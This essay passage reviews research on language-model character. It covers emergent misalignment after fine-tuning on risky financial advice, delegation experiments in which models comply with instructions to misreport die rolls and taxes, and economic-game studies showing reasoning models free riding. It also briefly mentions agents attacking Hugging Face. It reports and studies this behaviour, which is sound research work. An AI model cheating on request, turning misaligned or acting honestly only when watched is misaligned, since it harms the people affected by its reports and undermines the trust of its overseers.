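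The earlier character does not seem to disappear either. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a model whose misaligned answers rose from none to 40.7 per cent after training on risky financial advice. The researchers then pushed its internal activity in a direction they had linked to honesty in the original model, and the rate fell to between 21 and 24 per cent. Betley and colleagues also cite evidence that a few harmless examples, even from a different subject, can greatly reduce the problem.

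People don't usually generalise like this. A careless programmer, for example, does not start recommending murder. A model's bad traits may be more closely linked than a person's because the model learned them partly from stock villains. Whatever the reason, good behaviour seems less secure in a model than in an honest adult. Tice and colleagues tried and failed to prevent emergent misalignment with extra text about good AIs.

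### Will a model cheat when someone asks it to?

A user can get a model to cheat without retraining it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 390 people write instructions for someone else to report ten die rolls for them, with higher numbers earning more money. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people and to four language models from 2023 and 2024. In a second experiment, the instructions were about declaring income, and cheating took money from the Red Cross.

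When instructed to cheat as much as possible, people complied only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, although they lost money by refusing. The models complied about 95 per cent of the time with the die rolls and 60 per cent with the tax. When instructed to be honest, both people and models nearly always complied.

The researchers also tried reminding the models to be honest. A general statement that dishonesty violates fairness did little to stop three of the four from cheating on the die rolls. The most effective reminder was a flat ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. Köbis and colleagues suggest the models cheated less on tax because tax is associated with a well-known norm. If so, the models had learned the norm but did not readily apply it to an unfamiliar task with dice.

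This is closer to Milgram's experiments than to a test of moral restraint, because the models had no money to gain and had to choose between obeying someone and refusing to do wrong. Post-training rewards models for following instructions, so it may have taught them to put obedience first. Newer models may behave differently. But training on text with many examples of people refusing to cheat for their employers did not make these models refuse reliably.

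Using a machine also made people less honest. About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported their own rolls, which the experimenters could see. Only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy when they instead set a machine's dial, which ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The dial let them profit from cheating without telling the machine how to cheat, much as players in the dictator game could avoid finding out whom they were hurting.

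### How models play economic games

Models often look generous in a single decision. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave away more than people did in the dictator game. But models behave less like people over several rounds.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had groups of models play a ten-round public goods game. In the first round, eight of 11 models contributed about as much as people do. People's contributions usually fall as the game goes on, and by the end no model matched the human level. In another game, just swapping the order of the two options reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

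Models may act like people partly because their training text describes famous experiments. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally, a rejection leaves both with nothing. In his version, the second player got 40 points out of 100 for rejecting, so rejecting any offer below 40 earned more points than accepting it. Only one of 12 models changed its answers to fit the new rule. A model that plays the usual version sensibly may therefore not be responding to the situation.

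Models also enforce cooperation differently from people. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as people did in a game with rewards and punishments, averaging 18.7 tokens to their 18.3. But people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Groups of models that rarely punish may have trouble with a determined free rider. The paper's main finding is that models trained to reason at length often become free riders. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from six games. Its title comes from Rand, Greene and Nowak's study of people, whose result has mostly failed to replicate, so it would be risky to explain the human and model findings in the same way.

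Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used 120 pairs of models to predict more than 10,000 real human decisions. Each pair consisted of the same model before and after post-training. In games with several rounds, the pretrained model predicted better in nearly ten times as many comparisons as the post-trained one. In one-round games, the post-trained models did better. The researchers think post-training moves models towards how people are supposed to play and away from habits such as returning favours and taking revenge. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) also found that post-training made models worse at matching human behaviour, across model families and sizes.

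*Coopshift* (2026) measured how much models from seven families cooperate, rather than how well they predict people. Post-trained models cooperated less when they could see more past rounds, and in six of the seven families this drop was larger than before post-training. When they could see a long history, post-trained models cooperated less on average than pretrained models in all six games with two options. They also reduced their cooperation more sharply than pretrained models when cooperating required a larger sacrifice.

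These results count against the idea that post-training brings out the kindest character a model has learned. Post-training may make a model generous to a stranger but calculating towards a partner. The results don't necessarily mean that post-training makes models selfish, because many people also contribute only if others do, and a player who has just seen several betrayals has good reason to stop contributing.

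### Which predictions did the tests support?

The best-supported prediction is that a model learns to imitate both honest people and cheats, and that training or a request can lead it to imitate the cheats. Emergent misalignment shows this for training, and the delegation experiments show it for requests. The prediction that restraint will fail in unfamiliar situations has some support, since models cheated more on the dice task than on the tax task and mostly failed to adjust to the altered ultimatum game. But people who believe norms are learned would expect this too, so it is only weak evidence that models lack inborn social drives.

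The Cosmos Institute's view implies that larger models should behave better even without better post-training. Betley and colleagues report that larger models in most families are more prone to emergent misalignment, and Ji and colleagues found that larger models lost good behaviour faster. But these results concern how easily training can make a model behave worse, so a large model that hasn't had such training may still behave better than a small one.

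None of these experiments compared a model that expected someone to check its work with one that did not, so they can't show whether models are honest only when they might get caught. They also did not test Byrnes's prediction that long reinforcement learning would gradually erode what a model learned from people. Free riding by reasoning models may be an early sign of this, because developers usually train them with rewards for correct answers, but keeping tokens in a game is much milder than ruthlessness. Small games and multiple-choice questions are also weak evidence of what capable agents will do when they can act in the world, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.
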